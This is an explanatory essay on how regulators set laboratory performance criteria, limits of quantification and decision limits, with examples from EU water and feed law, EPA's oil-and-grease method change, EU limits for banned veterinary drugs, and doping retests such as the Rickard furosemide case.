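In 2026 the committee approved criteria for individual aflatoxins, which are poisons made by moulds, in certain spices, nuts and dried figs. It dropped the criteria for total aflatoxins but kept the legal limit on the total. Criteria for a total may be a problem because a laboratory could apply the required LOQ to each toxin separately. Suppose the limit for four aflatoxins together is 10 µg/kg and the criteria require an LOQ of 4 µg/kg. A laboratory with that LOQ for each toxin could not quantify any of them in a food containing 3.9 µg/kg of each, even though the total of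 15.6 µg/kg is well over the limit. If each toxin instead needs an LOQ of 1 µg/kg, the laboratory can miss at most 4 µg/kg in total.

### Performance criteria for European water

EU countries monitor rivers, lakes and groundwater for pollutants and compare the results with environmental quality standards, which are concentrations that should not be exceeded. *Commission Directive 2009/90/EC* (2009) requires the tests to have a measurement uncertainty of no more than 50% at the level of the standard and a limit of quantification (LOQ) of no more than 30% of the standard.

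The uncertainty figure covers two standard deviations, or about 95% of results. If the standard for a pollutant is 0.01 µg/L, a test that just qualifies has a margin of 0.005 µg/L either way, so water that contains exactly 0.01 µg/L would usually give a reading between 0.005 and 0.015 µg/L. The test's LOQ has to be 0.003 µg/L or lower.

Suppose a laboratory meets that requirement and takes 12 samples over a year, all below 0.003 µg/L. To calculate the mean, it counts each result as half the LOQ, or 0.0015 µg/L. The directive requires it to report a mean below the LOQ only as "less than" the LOQ, so it reports "less than 0.003 µg/L". This is enough to show that the water meets the standard.

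Now suppose the lowest LOQ any laboratory can achieve is 0.02 µg/L, twice the standard. Two rivers contain 0.001 and 0.018 µg/L throughout the year. All 24 samples are below the LOQ, so the laboratory enters 0.01 for each of them and gets a mean of 0.01 for both rivers. That mean equals the standard, but it is determined entirely by the LOQ. With an LOQ of 0.03, the same calculation would give 0.015 and appear to show a violation even in pure water. The requirement to report "less than 0.02" prevents this false precision, but it leaves no way to tell the clean river from the one with almost twice the permitted concentration.

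Under a 2013 amendment to Directive 2008/105/EC, which contains the standards, authorities leave such a result out when they assess the chemical status of the water. This is fairer than guessing, but the more polluted river can then receive a good rating if its other pollutants are within their limits. A public report should name the omitted substances, since readers will otherwise assume that somebody checked them.

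### What laboratories do when no test qualifies

If no test meets the two requirements, the European Commission tells countries to use the "best available techniques not entailing excessive costs". The rule then changes from performance criteria to something close to a best available method, with a limit on cost.

The directive does not define excessive costs. Suppose two countries share a river and the standard is still 0.01 µg/L. An ordinary test has an LOQ of 0.02, while a much more expensive one has an LOQ of 0.005, which is still too high to qualify. The upstream country considers the cost of the second test excessive and reports "less than 0.02". The downstream country pays for it, measures 0.012 and records a failure. Both have followed the directive, but the downstream country appears to have dirtier water because it paid for the more sensitive test.

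On a literal reading, cost matters only when no qualifying method exists. If one specialised laboratory achieved an LOQ of 0.003, everyone might lose the exemption, however expensive that laboratory's test was. Countries would have good reason to dispute whether a method used in a single laboratory is available.

Even with these gaps, the European rule would have been stricter about Method 608 than American law was. For the Washington PCB criterion of 0.00017 µg/L, it would require an LOQ of about 0.00005 µg/L. Method 608 has an LOQ of 0.5 µg/L, roughly 10,000 times too high. Method 1668C might meet the requirement at its best, but background contamination could prevent a laboratory from reaching that performance. If so, Ecology would have had to look for the best affordable test, and it could not have chosen Method 608 just because EPA had listed no other.

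The directive doesn't limit how far a fallback test may fall short of the 30% target. A maximum LOQ for these tests would prevent the worst outcomes. For example, the directive could accept tests that miss the target but reject those with an LOQ above the standard itself, unless the country published its reasons.

### The 2026 revision of EU water law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026) revised the EU's lists of water pollutants and many of the standards. Its articles leave Directive 2009/90/EC unchanged, so the 50% and 30% requirements still apply. Countries have until December 2027 to put the changes into national law.

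The revision still affects laboratories because the required LOQ moves with the standard. If a standard falls from 0.01 to 0.001 µg/L, the required LOQ falls from 0.003 to 0.0003 µg/L without a change to the directive on testing. The new law revises the standards for 14 substances already on the surface water list and adds 25 entries. The European Parliament and Council concede in the law's preamble that the tests on the market are "not always sensitive enough" for the proposed standards, so countries will probably need the fallback more often.

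The new law also introduces a standard for the sum of 25 PFAS in surface water. Under Directive 2009/90/EC, laboratories calculating such a sum count any component below the LOQ as zero. If a laboratory has an LOQ of 1 ng/L for each of the 25 and a river contains 0.9 ng/L of each, the laboratory reports a total of zero, although the true total, without weighting for toxicity, is 22.5 ng/L. A more sensitive laboratory would report almost the full amount. Better sensitivity can therefore only raise the PFAS total, unlike the total for dioxins in food, which it can only lower because undetected compounds count at the LOQ. This gives an authority a reason to avoid better PFAS tests unless the 30% rule forces it to use them.

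Countries monitor the pollutants on the law's watch lists to find out whether those pollutants need a standard. The law requires the European Chemicals Agency to propose a test and a maximum acceptable LOQ for each one. This maximum has to be set directly because there is no standard from which to calculate 30%. It gives countries a common minimum level of performance, which the fallback in the 2009 directive lacks.

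The preamble also supports PAN Europe's account of the 0.1 µg/L limit for pesticides. It says the sensitivity of the tests available in the 1980s constrained the groundwater value, so the value may not protect people or the environment well enough. The Commission must consider revising it at the next review, due by May 2032.

### A fixed level for "zero" in animal feed

The EU does not allow genetically modified (GM) feed on the market without authorisation. It imports large quantities of crops from countries that grow many GM varieties, and a cargo can contain traces of a variety that is legal there but not yet in the EU. Under the EU's zero-tolerance policy for such traces, official laboratories had to decide what counted as zero. The European Commission acknowledged in Regulation 619/2011 that laboratories used different sampling methods and rules for interpreting results, so they could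 reach different conclusions about whether a product was legal.

The regulation set a level of 0.1% of the feed's mass. The European Commission calls this a "technical zero" because it is the lowest level at which official laboratories get satisfactorily reproducible results. If a cargo contains 0.03% of a GM maize awaiting authorisation, a laboratory with a limit of detection of 0.01% detects it, while one with a limit of 0.05% does not. Without a defined zero, the cargo's acceptance would depend on which laboratory tested it, but under the 0.1% level it passes at both.

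The regulation's name for the 0.1% is "minimum required performance limit", which is confusingly close to WADA's term. WADA's MRPL is only a minimum standard for laboratories, whereas the feed regulation's 0.1% is both the level that laboratories must be able to measure and the level at which feed becomes illegal. Buying a more sensitive instrument therefore does not tighten the rule.

Laboratories may only use a quantitative method that the EU's reference laboratory has validated for the particular genetic modification. They must also show that repeated measurements at 0.1% have a relative standard deviation of no more than 25%. The rule therefore combines a list of approved methods with a performance requirement for the laboratory.

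The 0.1% level applies only to feed, and only to two groups of GM material. The first is material that another country has authorised, for which an EU application has been pending for more than three months and the EU's food safety authority has not identified a likely risk below 0.1%. The second is material whose EU authorisation has expired. Authorities must still record findings below the level and report them every year, or immediately if they recur over three months. They can therefore still use traces as a warning without making the importer liable for them.

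The level applies to each genetic modification separately, so the total unauthorised content can be higher. A feed containing five unauthorised modifications at 0.08% each would comply, even though 0.4% of it was unauthorised. That may be tolerable for material with no identified health risk at such levels, but it would be a poor model for a group of toxic chemicals with similar effects.

### Laboratories that qualify and still disagree

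The technical zero removes the disagreement about traces, but laboratories can still disagree about feed just above 0.1%. They subtract their measurement uncertainty from the result and treat the feed as illegal only if the remainder is at least 0.1%. Each laboratory works out its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is a fixed share of the result, the lowest reading that leads to rejection is:

lowest failing reading = 0.1% ÷ (1 − relative uncertainty)

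A laboratory with an uncertainty of 20% rejects feed at readings of 0.125% or more, while one with an uncertainty of 50% rejects it only at 0.2% or more. A cargo that reads 0.15% at both laboratories therefore fails at the first and passes at the second. Both laboratories can meet the requirement, because the permitted standard deviation of 25% would on its own produce an uncertainty of about 50%.

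In practice this favours importers whose cargo goes to a less precise laboratory. WADA avoids the problem for threshold substances by publishing one decision limit for everyone. The Commission could do the same for feed by fixing an action level of, say, 0.2%. Precise laboratories would then have to ignore some violations they could prove, but that seems acceptable for the sake of equal treatment when no health risk is involved. For a serious poison, it would be better to require laboratories to be more precise.

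Results can also differ because of sampling, which no requirement for the instrument can prevent. The regulation gives the mass of 10,000 grains for each crop, which is 3 kg for maize and 40 g for rapeseed. If 0.1% of the grains are GM, a random sample of 10,000 contains ten of them on average, but will often contain seven or thirteen by chance. A sample of 1,000 grains would contain one on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. The regulation therefore sets rules for sampling as well as for the test.

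Laboratories may also measure different things under the same name. The Codex methods committee encountered this problem when it reviewed food allergen tests. Leprêtre reports that some milk kits measure all milk proteins, while others measure one group, such as casein, and convert the result to total milk protein. Suppose a biscuit contains whey powder, which has very little casein. A casein kit could show almost no milk protein, even with an excellent limit of detection and precision, because its conversion factor is based on ordinary milk. Performance criteria need to define what is being measured first, or a laboratory can meet every numerical requirement with a test that misses the allergen.

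### The cost of proving performance

Under performance criteria, each laboratory has to prove that its chosen method is good enough, whereas one validation of a designated method can serve every laboratory that uses it. Directive 2009/90/EC requires laboratories to validate and document their methods to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, or an equivalent. They must also analyse reference materials with known contents and take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and scores their results. The reference materials and proficiency tests must cover concentrations relevant to the quality standards, which is hard to arrange where few laboratories can measure levels that low.

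The Codex approach also creates an obstacle for new methods, because the precision figures must come from collaborative trials. A laboratory that develops a better test has to persuade others to learn the method and spend time on a trial before the test can qualify. The freedom to choose a test is therefore most useful for common contaminants such as lead, where many laboratories already have suitable methods and data.

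The feed regulation partly addresses this burden through the authorisation process. A company that wants to sell a GM crop in the EU must submit a test for it. The reference laboratory validates and publishes the test, and every official laboratory can then use it. The drawback is that the technical zero depends on a company having applied for approval. If a GM variety escapes from a field trial abroad and no company seeks EU approval, the 0.1% rule does not cover it, and laboratories may not have a validated test for it.

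The European Parliament and Council want the Commission to report by November 2027 on a joint water-monitoring facility that countries could choose to use. Smaller countries could send it samples for the most difficult pollutants instead of each paying to develop and validate a test. Their results would also be easier to compare, since they would come from the same laboratory. But an error at that laboratory would affect all their results, so participating countries should still send some duplicate samples elsewhere.

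## Changing the method after the rule is in force

Performance criteria let a laboratory switch to a better test without an amendment to the rule. The switch can still change which samples comply, because the new test may give higher or lower results than the old one on the same sample. To avoid changing the rule's strictness by accident, an authority should first run a bridging study, which compares the two methods on the same samples. It should then decide whether to convert the limit to the new method's scale, announce a date for the change, and specify which samples the new method applies to.

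### Keeping or converting the limit

Suppose the limit for a contaminant is 100, and a bridging study finds that a new test reads 15% higher than the old one. If the authority adopts the new test and keeps the limit at 100, samples that would have read more than about 87 on the old test now fail, because 100 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 87. Raising the limit to 115 keeps the rule as strict as before.

| Old reading | New reading | Old test, limit 100 | New test, limit 100 | New test, limit 115 |
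|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 92 | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| 90 | 103.5 | Complies | Exceeds | Complies |
| 105 | 120.75 | Exceeds | Exceeds | Exceeds |

Converting the limit is right if the evidence behind it came from the old test. If toxicologists found that harm begins at 100 on the old test, it begins at 115 on the new one. Converting is also right for a method-defined quantity, such as dietary fibre, if the authority wants to keep the requirement as it was.

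The authority should keep the limit at 100 if the limit refers to the true content and the new test measures that content more accurately. In that case, the old test was passing samples that exceeded the limit, and converting the limit to 115 would let them keep passing. The authority should still publish 87 as the old-test equivalent of the limit, so that a producer whose product has read 90 on the old test for years knows the product will fail. It should also give producers time to adapt, which matters less after a conversion because few verdicts change.

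An average difference of 15% between two tests can hide large differences between foods. Suppose the new test gives the same readings as the old one for juice but reads 30% higher for jam. If the limit rises from 100 to 115, a juice that failed with a reading of 110 on the old test now passes. A jam that passed with a reading of 90 now reads 117 and fails. The authority needs either a separate conversion for each food or no conversion.

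### How EPA replaced a banned solvent

American discharge permits, for example, often limit "oil and grease" in wastewater. To measure it, a laboratory mixes the water with a solvent, evaporates the solvent and weighs what it extracted. This procedure determines what counts as oil and grease, so changing the solvent in effect redefines the pollutant. The old solvent was CFC-113, a Freon that damages the ozone layer. EPA's *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Oil and Grease* (1999) approved a method that uses hexane instead. EPA estimated that more than 10,000 permits contained a limit for oil and grease.

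In EPA's studies, hexane extracted about 96% as much material as Freon on average. If that held everywhere, an unchanged limit of 100 would loosen slightly, to the equivalent of 104 on the old scale. EPA recommended switching to hexane without converting limits. It argued that the 4% difference was not statistically significant, because the error in these measurements is about 10%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 76% to 116%.

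That argument is weak because the range reflects the error in a single measurement, and an average over many samples is much more precise. EPA had better evidence from a 1997 check on laboratories, in which 1,101 results with Freon and 353 with hexane both averaged 11.4 mg/L. With that many results, a 4% difference would probably have shown up.

Neither average protects a plant whose waste contains an unusual mixture of greases, so EPA let dischargers run their own bridging studies. Under the procedure in EPA (2000), the laboratory tests three portions of wastewater by each method on each of seven days, spread over at least 30 days, for a total of 42 analyses. It first calculates whether the methods differ by more than the scatter among repeated measurements would explain. If they do, it then calculates whether the difference is similar from sample to sample. If the difference varies significantly,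 EPA advises against using any conversion factor, because no single factor would fit all the samples.

The guidance also tells laboratories to change only the solvent during the study. Many wanted to adopt a new extraction technique at the same time, but a study that changed both could not separate their effects. If nearly all the results are too low to measure reliably, the study cannot produce a reliable factor, so EPA suggests switching directly.

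EPA's conversion formula has a flaw, however. When one method reads higher than another by a steady percentage, the natural correction is to multiply every reading by a constant. EPA instead divides the average logarithm of the old method's readings by that of the new method's, and in effect raises each new reading to that power. Suppose Freon always extracts 10% more than hexane, and the samples in the study average 20 mg/L by hexane. The formula correctly converts 20 to 22, but it converts 100 to about 116 instead of 110.

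A bridging study is possible only while laboratories can still run the old method. Some commenters on EPA's proposal wanted an immediate end to Freon, while others wanted a delay of up to 36 months. EPA kept the Freon methods on its list because it expected laboratories to be exempt from the ban until 2005. Its lawyers then concluded that the Clean Air Act allowed no such exemption after 1999, so EPA urged worried dischargers to run their comparisons before the solvent ran out. EPA's *Oil and Grease Measurements Frequent Questions* records that it withdrew the Freon methods in March 2007, nearly eight years after approving the replacement. Evaluators who revise a test suite for AI models face a similar deadline if they will lose access to the older models.

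### Dated versions and the version in force

A rule can refer to a particular edition of a method or to whichever version is in force. Part 136, EPA's list of approved tests, refers to dated editions. NIST's *n-Hexane Extractable Material (HEM; Oil and Grease)*, an entry in a federal database, shows that Part 136 incorporates the 1999 edition of the hexane method. A later edition is not approved until EPA adds it to the list.

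Many new editions come from private standards bodies such as ASTM International. EPA's *How to Get Methods Approved* explains that federal law requires EPA to adopt these bodies' methods unless doing so would conflict with other laws or be impractical. Each new edition must still go through EPA's usual rulemaking, which keeps a public authority responsible for the law but delays updates, as with the proposed replacement for the old PCB tests.

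When a rule refers to whichever version of a method is in force, the body that writes the method can in effect make the law. Suppose a rule sets a limit of 100 "by the current edition", and a standards committee publishes an edition with a better extraction step that gives results 15% higher. The limit tightens on the day of publication to the equivalent of 87 under the old edition. Committee members may never have discussed the limit, and some may work for companies that sell the new equipment or compete with the producers affected by the change. But laboratories get corrections at once, and nobody has to keep using an edition with a known mistake.

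A reasonable compromise is to accept new editions automatically if a bridging study finds no meaningful difference near the limit. The authority responsible for the limit would need to decide whether to accept any edition that shifts the readings.

### EPA's approval of equivalent tests

A laboratory or manufacturer can also ask EPA to accept a test that is not on the list. EPA's *Protocol for Review and Validation of Alternate Test Procedures* (2018) covers modified versions of listed tests that measure the same pollutant with the same technique. A test with a different kind of detector goes through a separate protocol. Smaller changes may need no approval. For example, a laboratory can modify a listed test to reduce interference or cost if it keeps substantially the same chemistry and meets EPA's other conditions.

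For most pollutants, the applicant has to show that the alternate test meets the quality-control criteria of the approved one, but tests that meet the same criteria can still give different readings. If the criteria accept recoveries from 70% to 110%, an approved test that recovers 75% and an alternate that recovers 105% both qualify, yet the alternate reads 40% higher on the same water. A discharger close to its limit would have good reason to stay with the approved test.

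EPA is stricter about method-defined quantities such as oil and grease, and recommends side-by-side studies to check that the two tests don't differ systematically. This distinction makes sense because a test that extracts more "oil and grease" is measuring a different quantity, rather than getting closer to a true amount as a test that recovers more of a chemical does.

The evidence EPA expects depends on how widely laboratories will use the test, because a large trial can be too expensive for a small company. One laboratory's results may be enough for a test with a narrow use. For nationwide use, EPA's *Alternate Test Procedures* calls for data from several laboratories and a comparison with the approved test. After a favourable review, EPA must still amend Part 136 through formal rulemaking before the test is approved.

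A plant doesn't have to wait for that. Under eCFR's *Approval of alternate test procedures for limited use*, it can apply through its state agency, and an EPA regional official decides. The application includes data comparing the test with the reference method, but EPA generally waives this requirement if its nationwide review has already ended in a recommendation. The official can approve the test for one plant or for several in the region. Site-specific approval can be quick, as it was for the PCB test at the Boeing cleanup site.

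### A deliberate tightening for banned drugs in food

Sometimes an authority wants a better test to make the rule stricter. In animals raised for food, the EU bans chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that can cause a fatal blood disorder, and nitrofurans, another group of antimicrobial drugs. Inspectors compare residues of these drugs with a "reference point for action", and food at or above that level may not enter the food chain. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/1871* (2019) lowered the levels. *Reduction of limits for prohibited substances*, published by the testing laboratory Aromalab, gives the old levels.

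| Substance | Before 28 November 2022 | From 28 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chloramphenicol | 0.3 µg/kg | 0.15 µg/kg |
| Each nitrofuran breakdown product | 1.0 µg/kg | 0.5 µg/kg |

The European Commission explained that the old levels reflected only what laboratories could detect and confirm, not how toxic the drugs were. The EU's food safety authority had since assessed the risks and found uncertainties that it could not resolve. The Commission therefore wanted laboratories to improve their tests so that inspectors could enforce the lowest possible concentrations. It adopted the regulation in November 2019 but kept the old levels in force for three years to give laboratories time to adapt.

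The regulation requires these levels to follow the lowest concentration that official laboratories can measure, which resembles a best available method. But a level changes only when the European Commission consults the reference laboratories and amends the number, not when a laboratory buys a better instrument. When the level for chloramphenicol fell on 28 November 2022, honey containing 0.2 µg/kg went from below the level to above it, whichever laboratory tested it. Authorities must still investigate confirmed traces below the level, since these may be a sign of illegal use.

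The regulation is less clear about which food the new levels cover, because it gives a start date but does not specify whether that means the date of production, sampling or analysis. Suppose a company froze shrimp containing 0.2 µg/kg of chloramphenicol in October 2022 and an inspector tested it in December. On a literal reading, the shrimp would fail, although its chloramphenicol content was below the level in force when the company froze it. That may be acceptable for a banned drug, but the regulation should state which date counts.

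Residues that did not come from the drug can also exceed the lower levels. Inspectors detect the nitrofuran drug nitrofurazone through a breakdown product called semicarbazide, which also occurs naturally in crayfish at concentrations above 0.5 µg/kg. The 2019 text made an exception for crayfish. The consolidated text, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/1871* (2024), contains another exception, added two years after the new levels took effect, for gelatine, whey, milk powder and several other foods in which processing can produce semicarbazide.

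In all these foods, a semicarbazide reading now counts only if the laboratory also finds a breakdown product of another nitrofuran. A farmer who used nitrofurazone alone might therefore escape enforcement. Before the levels took effect, the European Commission could have had laboratories test a wide range of foods from untreated animals. That might have revealed the problem in time to look for a better marker.

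### The Rickard case and stored samples

Most authorities test a sample soon after taking it, so they rarely have to decide whether a new method applies to old samples. Sports bodies, however, store samples so that they can retest them with newer methods. The case of the Australian swimmer Brenton Rickard shows how such retesting can go wrong.

Rickard gave a urine sample on 1 August 2012, during the London Olympics. In 2020 the International Olympic Committee (IOC) had it reanalysed, and the laboratory found furosemide, a diuretic that can hide other drugs. In an email to his teammates, published by the swimming news site SwimSwam, Rickard gave the concentration as 6 ng/mL. In 2012, he said, laboratories only had to be able to detect concentrations of 250 ng/mL or more, about 40 times as much. He had swum in the heats of a relay in which Australia won bronze, so his teammates could have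 lost their medals too.

The 250 ng/mL figure was a minimum standard for laboratories, not an amount athletes were allowed, so any amount of furosemide broke the rules in both 2012 and 2020. The rule stayed the same between those years, and only the laboratory's ability to detect the drug changed.

Rickard thought the furosemide came from contaminated over-the-counter medicines he had taken in the week before the test. To reduce or avoid a penalty, he had to show how the drug entered his body, but after eight years he had no physical evidence. Even a complete list of his medicines would have been of limited use without the tablets. Contador had a similar problem a month after eating the steak he blamed for his positive test.

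The Court of Arbitration for Sport heard *International Olympic Committee v. Brenton Rickard* (2020) on 9 November 2020. While the case was pending, WADA changed the rule. Its Executive Committee approved new reporting levels on 20 May 2021, according to Sport Resolutions' *WADA publishes Stakeholder Notices relating to meat and diuretics contamination cases*. From 1 June, laboratories were not to report furosemide and five other diuretics below 20 ng/mL. Jones, O'Connor and Hogan (2021), in *IOC decision to withdraw doping case against Aussie Olympian sparks major changes*, note an exception for sports with weight classes, where athletes can use diuretics to lose weight quickly.

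The IOC then dropped the case. Jones and colleagues attribute the decision to the new level, while Sports Integrity Initiative says only that this was "understood" to be the reason. By then the dispute had lasted 19 months. Ransom's *Swimming-Relieved Rickard hopes doping ordeal can help other athletes* reports that Rickard put his losses at 100,000 Australian dollars or more in legal fees and missed income. He had also been unable to take high-performance jobs in Australian sport.

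The case for retesting is that it makes doping riskier, because athletes may know what laboratories can detect today but can't know what they will detect in eight years. SwimSwam counts at least 122 positive retests of the London samples, while Jones and colleagues report about 60 cases. Retesting can also return medals to athletes who lost them to cheats.

The threat of a retest deters only people who dope deliberately, because an athlete who swallows a contaminated painkiller doesn't know there is anything to avoid. Retesting is therefore most useful for drugs that athletes seldom absorb by accident. With a common contaminant such as furosemide, finding a tiny trace after eight years adds little deterrence, and by then the athlete has probably lost the evidence that could clear him.

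The retest produced some evidence in Rickard's favour. The laboratory used modern methods and, according to his email, found no other banned substance, so there was no sign of a drug that the furosemide might have been hiding. The low concentration of furosemide proved little on its own, since it could have been left over from a larger dose.

The IOC had already accepted the argument about lost evidence when it brought no cases over low levels of clenbuterol in retested samples from Beijing. It is hard to see why it treated Rickard differently, since clenbuterol had no reporting level when the IOC retested those samples, just as furosemide had none when the IOC began his case.

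Dropping the case was fair, since WADA had introduced the level to reduce the risk of punishing athletes for contaminated medicines, and Rickard's reading was well below it. But the outcome depended heavily on timing. If the court had ruled against Rickard in early 2021, the new level would have come too late unless someone reopened the case. When WADA introduces a reporting level, it should say whether the level applies to pending cases and whether athletes can request a review of closed ones.

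A better rule for stored samples would settle these questions before retesting starts. Laboratories could use any new method, but for substances with known accidental sources they would apply the reporting level from the year of the sample or the year of the retest, whichever is higher. If no level exists, the sports body would need other evidence of doping before bringing a case over a concentration that laboratories did not have to detect when the athlete gave the sample. A swimmer with 6 ng/mL of furosemide and no other banned substance would then not face a hearing, but one whose stored sample contained a steroid with no known accidental source still would.

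## Calculating the cost of false findings and missed risks

A reporting level for stored samples would let some athletes who doped escape, but it would spare others who swallowed a contaminated medicine. To judge whether this trade-off is worthwhile, an authority needs to estimate how many of each the level would catch and how much harm each kind of mistake does. An authority can do this with a simple model.

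### An illustrative model

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose 1,000 athletes have traces of a banned drug in their urine. Of these, 990 absorbed it from contaminated food or medicine, and their median concentration is 1 ng/mL. The other 10 took it deliberately, and their median is 50 ng/mL.

Concentrations in each group follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. The geometric standard deviation is 3, so about two thirds of each group lie between a third of its median and three times its median. That range is 0.33 to 3 ng/mL for contaminated athletes and 17 to 150 ng/mL for users.

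To find the share of a group above a limit, first calculate how many standard deviations the limit is from the group's median on the logarithmic scale:

z = ln(limit ÷ median) ÷ ln(3)

A table of the normal distribution converts z into the share of athletes above the limit. For contaminated athletes and a limit of 5 ng/mL, z is 1.609 ÷ 1.099 = 1.465, which gives a share of 7.15%. The limit therefore flags 990 × 0.0715 = 71 contaminated athletes. For users, z is ln(0.1) ÷ ln(3) = −2.096, which gives a share of 98.2%, or 9.8 of the 10 users.

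| Limit (ng/mL) | Contaminated athletes flagged | Users flagged | Contaminated share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 8.0 | 28% |
| 5 | 71 | 9.8 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 729 | 10.0 | 99% |

Past some point, greater sensitivity adds almost nothing but false findings. Lowering the limit from 20 to 5 catches 1.8 more users and flags 68 more contaminated athletes, or about 37 for each extra user. Lowering it again to 0.5 catches only 0.18 more users, because hardly any are left to find, but flags another 658 contaminated athletes, or about 3,650 for each extra user.

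These results depend heavily on the spread of concentrations in the contaminated group. If the geometric standard deviation were 5 instead of 3 and the median stayed the same, a limit of 20 would flag 31 contaminated athletes instead of 3. An authority therefore needs data on the highest readings that accidental exposure produces, not just a typical reading.

### When the lowest limit wins

To compare limits, count the cost of one false finding as 1 and let w be the cost of one missed user:

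total cost = false findings + w × missed users

| Users among the 1,000 | w | Cost at 20 ng/mL | Cost at 5 ng/mL | Cost at 0.5 ng/mL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 71 | 729 |
| 10 | 100 | 205 | 89 | 729 |
| 300 | 1 | 63 | 55 | 515 |
| 300 | 100 | 6,066 | 591 | 516 |

If there are 10 users and the two mistakes are equally bad, the highest limit does the least harm. Треating a missed user as 100 times as bad as a false finding (w = 100) makes 5 ng/mL the best limit, and so does raising the number of users to 300. In these examples, the lowest limit is best only when both assumptions change. When w is 100, it is better than 5 ng/mL once users make up more than about 27% of the athletes with traces. With 10 users, w would have to exceed about 3,650 for the lowest limit to be better.

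Even in the last row, 0.5 is merely the best of three limits. In this model, the limit with the lowest total cost is:

best limit = 7.07 × (contaminated athletes ÷ (w × users))^0.31

The 7.07 is the square root of 1 × 50, where 1 and 50 are the two medians. The formula gives a limit of 29 ng/mL for the first row, 7 for the second and 2.2 for the last. Criminal courts weigh errors more as if a false finding were ten times as bad as a missed user. With that weighting, the best limit for 10 users is 59 ng/mL, and the test misses more than half of them.

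This formula does not include the laboratory's limit of detection (LOD). A laboratory has to be able to measure at the best limit, but being able to measure below it is not a reason to lower that limit.

A low limit does less harm if a finding leads to an investigation instead of a penalty. If investigators clear 95% of contaminated athletes but mistakenly clear 10% of users, about 3.5 contaminated athletes and 8.8 users would face a penalty at 5 ng/mL, compared with 3.2 and 8.0 at 20 ng/mL without an investigation. The lower limit with investigations is slightly better if penalizing a contaminated athlete is as bad as missing a user, but it takes 81 investigations to catch about one more user.

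### Doping tests without decision limits

The calculation requires a decision limit. In *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* (EMBO Reports, 2022), Nissen-Meyer, Skotland and Boye argue that most doping tests lack one. A low limit produces more false positives and a high one more false negatives. They conclude that without a limit, nobody can assess either error rate, and decisions become arbitrary.

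In the model, a laboratory that can detect 5 ng/mL clears 93% of contaminated athletes, while one that can detect 0.5 ng/mL clears only 26%. WADA could not give a single error rate for a system that included both. But the article slightly overstates the problem, because researchers could still estimate the rates for each laboratory at its own detection limit. Even with a decision limit, someone would still have to find out what concentrations contaminated athletes and users have in order to calculate the error rates.

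The best evidence for calling the decisions arbitrary is the case of Adam Seroczynski, a Polish canoeist who tested positive for clenbuterol at the 2008 Beijing Olympics. His urine contained less than 0.4 ng/mL, under a fifth of the concentration that laboratories had to be able to detect. He blamed contaminated meat. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) replied that other athletes would have tested positive if the food had been contaminated, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the finding against him. According to Nissen-Meyer and colleagues, the retested Beijing samples that the IOC later chose not to pursue had levels below 1 ng/mL, which the IOC and WADA considered most consistent with meat contamination. A decision limit of 1 ng/mL would have cleared Seroczynski too.

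The term "false positive" can mean a report of a drug that was never in the sample, or a correct finding of a trace in an athlete who did not dope. Critics writing in The Analytical Scientist use the second meaning when they count footballers who ate tainted meat as false positives. WADA suspended a laboratory in Malaysia after numerous false positives of the first kind, according to Play the Game's *New study points to systemic shortfalls of scientific integrity in anti-doping*. A laboratory can estimate the first error rate by testing samples known to be clean, but estimating the second requires data on accidental exposure.

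Nissen-Meyer and colleagues cite one estimate that more than 90% of positive tests come from unintentional use or recreational drugs, and another that at least 30% of elite athletes dope. Both can be true, since many athletes who dope may never test positive. Neither estimate can serve as the model's input, which is the share of athletes with traces who dope.

WADA does not appear to have answered the article. The closest reply is *EPO testing in anti-doping laboratories is no joke* (2016), which responds to an earlier article on the Irish sprinter Steven Colvert. The Cologne laboratory had interpreted a faint spreading of a band in a gel as synthetic EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells. The reply defends the data as excellent and the results as "clear and convincing", and notes that the methods had passed peer review. That supports the method in general, but it does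 not show how often experts misread a faint band. A blind trial with samples from known users and non-users would show how often this happens.

The article's timing also weakens its criticism a little. It cites WADA's 2019 list of performance levels, but WADA's formal minimum reporting levels took effect a few weeks before the article was published. For the substances they cover, those levels provide much of what the article recommends.

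### What guard bands can and cannot correct

In the model, laboratories measure every concentration exactly. Real measurements have errors, and authorities can allow for them with a guard band, as WADA does for threshold substances. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the intergovernmental body for legal measurement, describes two ways to place the band.

In guarded rejection, the authority acts only on readings some way above the limit. Suppose police use a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2% of the reading, and they want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h. In a bell curve, 99.9% corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations, so:

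lowest speed for a ticket = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.02 × 3.09) ≈ 107 km/h

Few drivers under the limit will get a ticket, but someone driving at 103 km/h will escape about 97 times in 100.

Guarded acceptance passes a product only if its reading is inside the limit by a set margin. With a lead limit of 0.05 mg/kg and a margin of 0.02 mg/kg, it passes a food only up to 0.03 mg/kg, while guarded rejection fails a food only above 0.07 mg/kg. A food that reads 0.04 mg/kg therefore fails under guarded acceptance but passes under guarded rejection. The choice determines who bears the risk from measurement uncertainty. Guarded rejection suits penalties on individuals, and guarded acceptance suits products whose failure could injure someone.

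OIML illustrates the drawback of guarded acceptance with a factory that makes 100 resistors, 10 of them defective. With a guard band, the inspection rejects nine of the defective resistors and lets one through. It also rejects seven good ones, so 44% of the rejected resistors were fine. OIML advises using a cost analysis to choose the acceptable risk and then calculating the guard band.

An authority can also compare the reading directly with the limit, which OIML calls simple acceptance. For a reading very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can approach 50%. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British accreditation body UKAS, explains that simple acceptance alone cannot define a valid decision rule. Simple acceptance is more defensible if the rule also caps the measurement uncertainty, as the European performance criteria for water do.

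The width of the guard band depends on the assumed distribution of errors as well as their size. LabRulez reproduces an example from Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists, in which a food sample reads 3.3 ng/g. Under the example's distribution, the highest acceptable reading is 3.6 ng/g, so the sample complies. A normal distribution would lower the limit to 3.2 ng/g, and the same sample would fail. The measurement clause should therefore specify the distribution or state the reading at which the authority will act.

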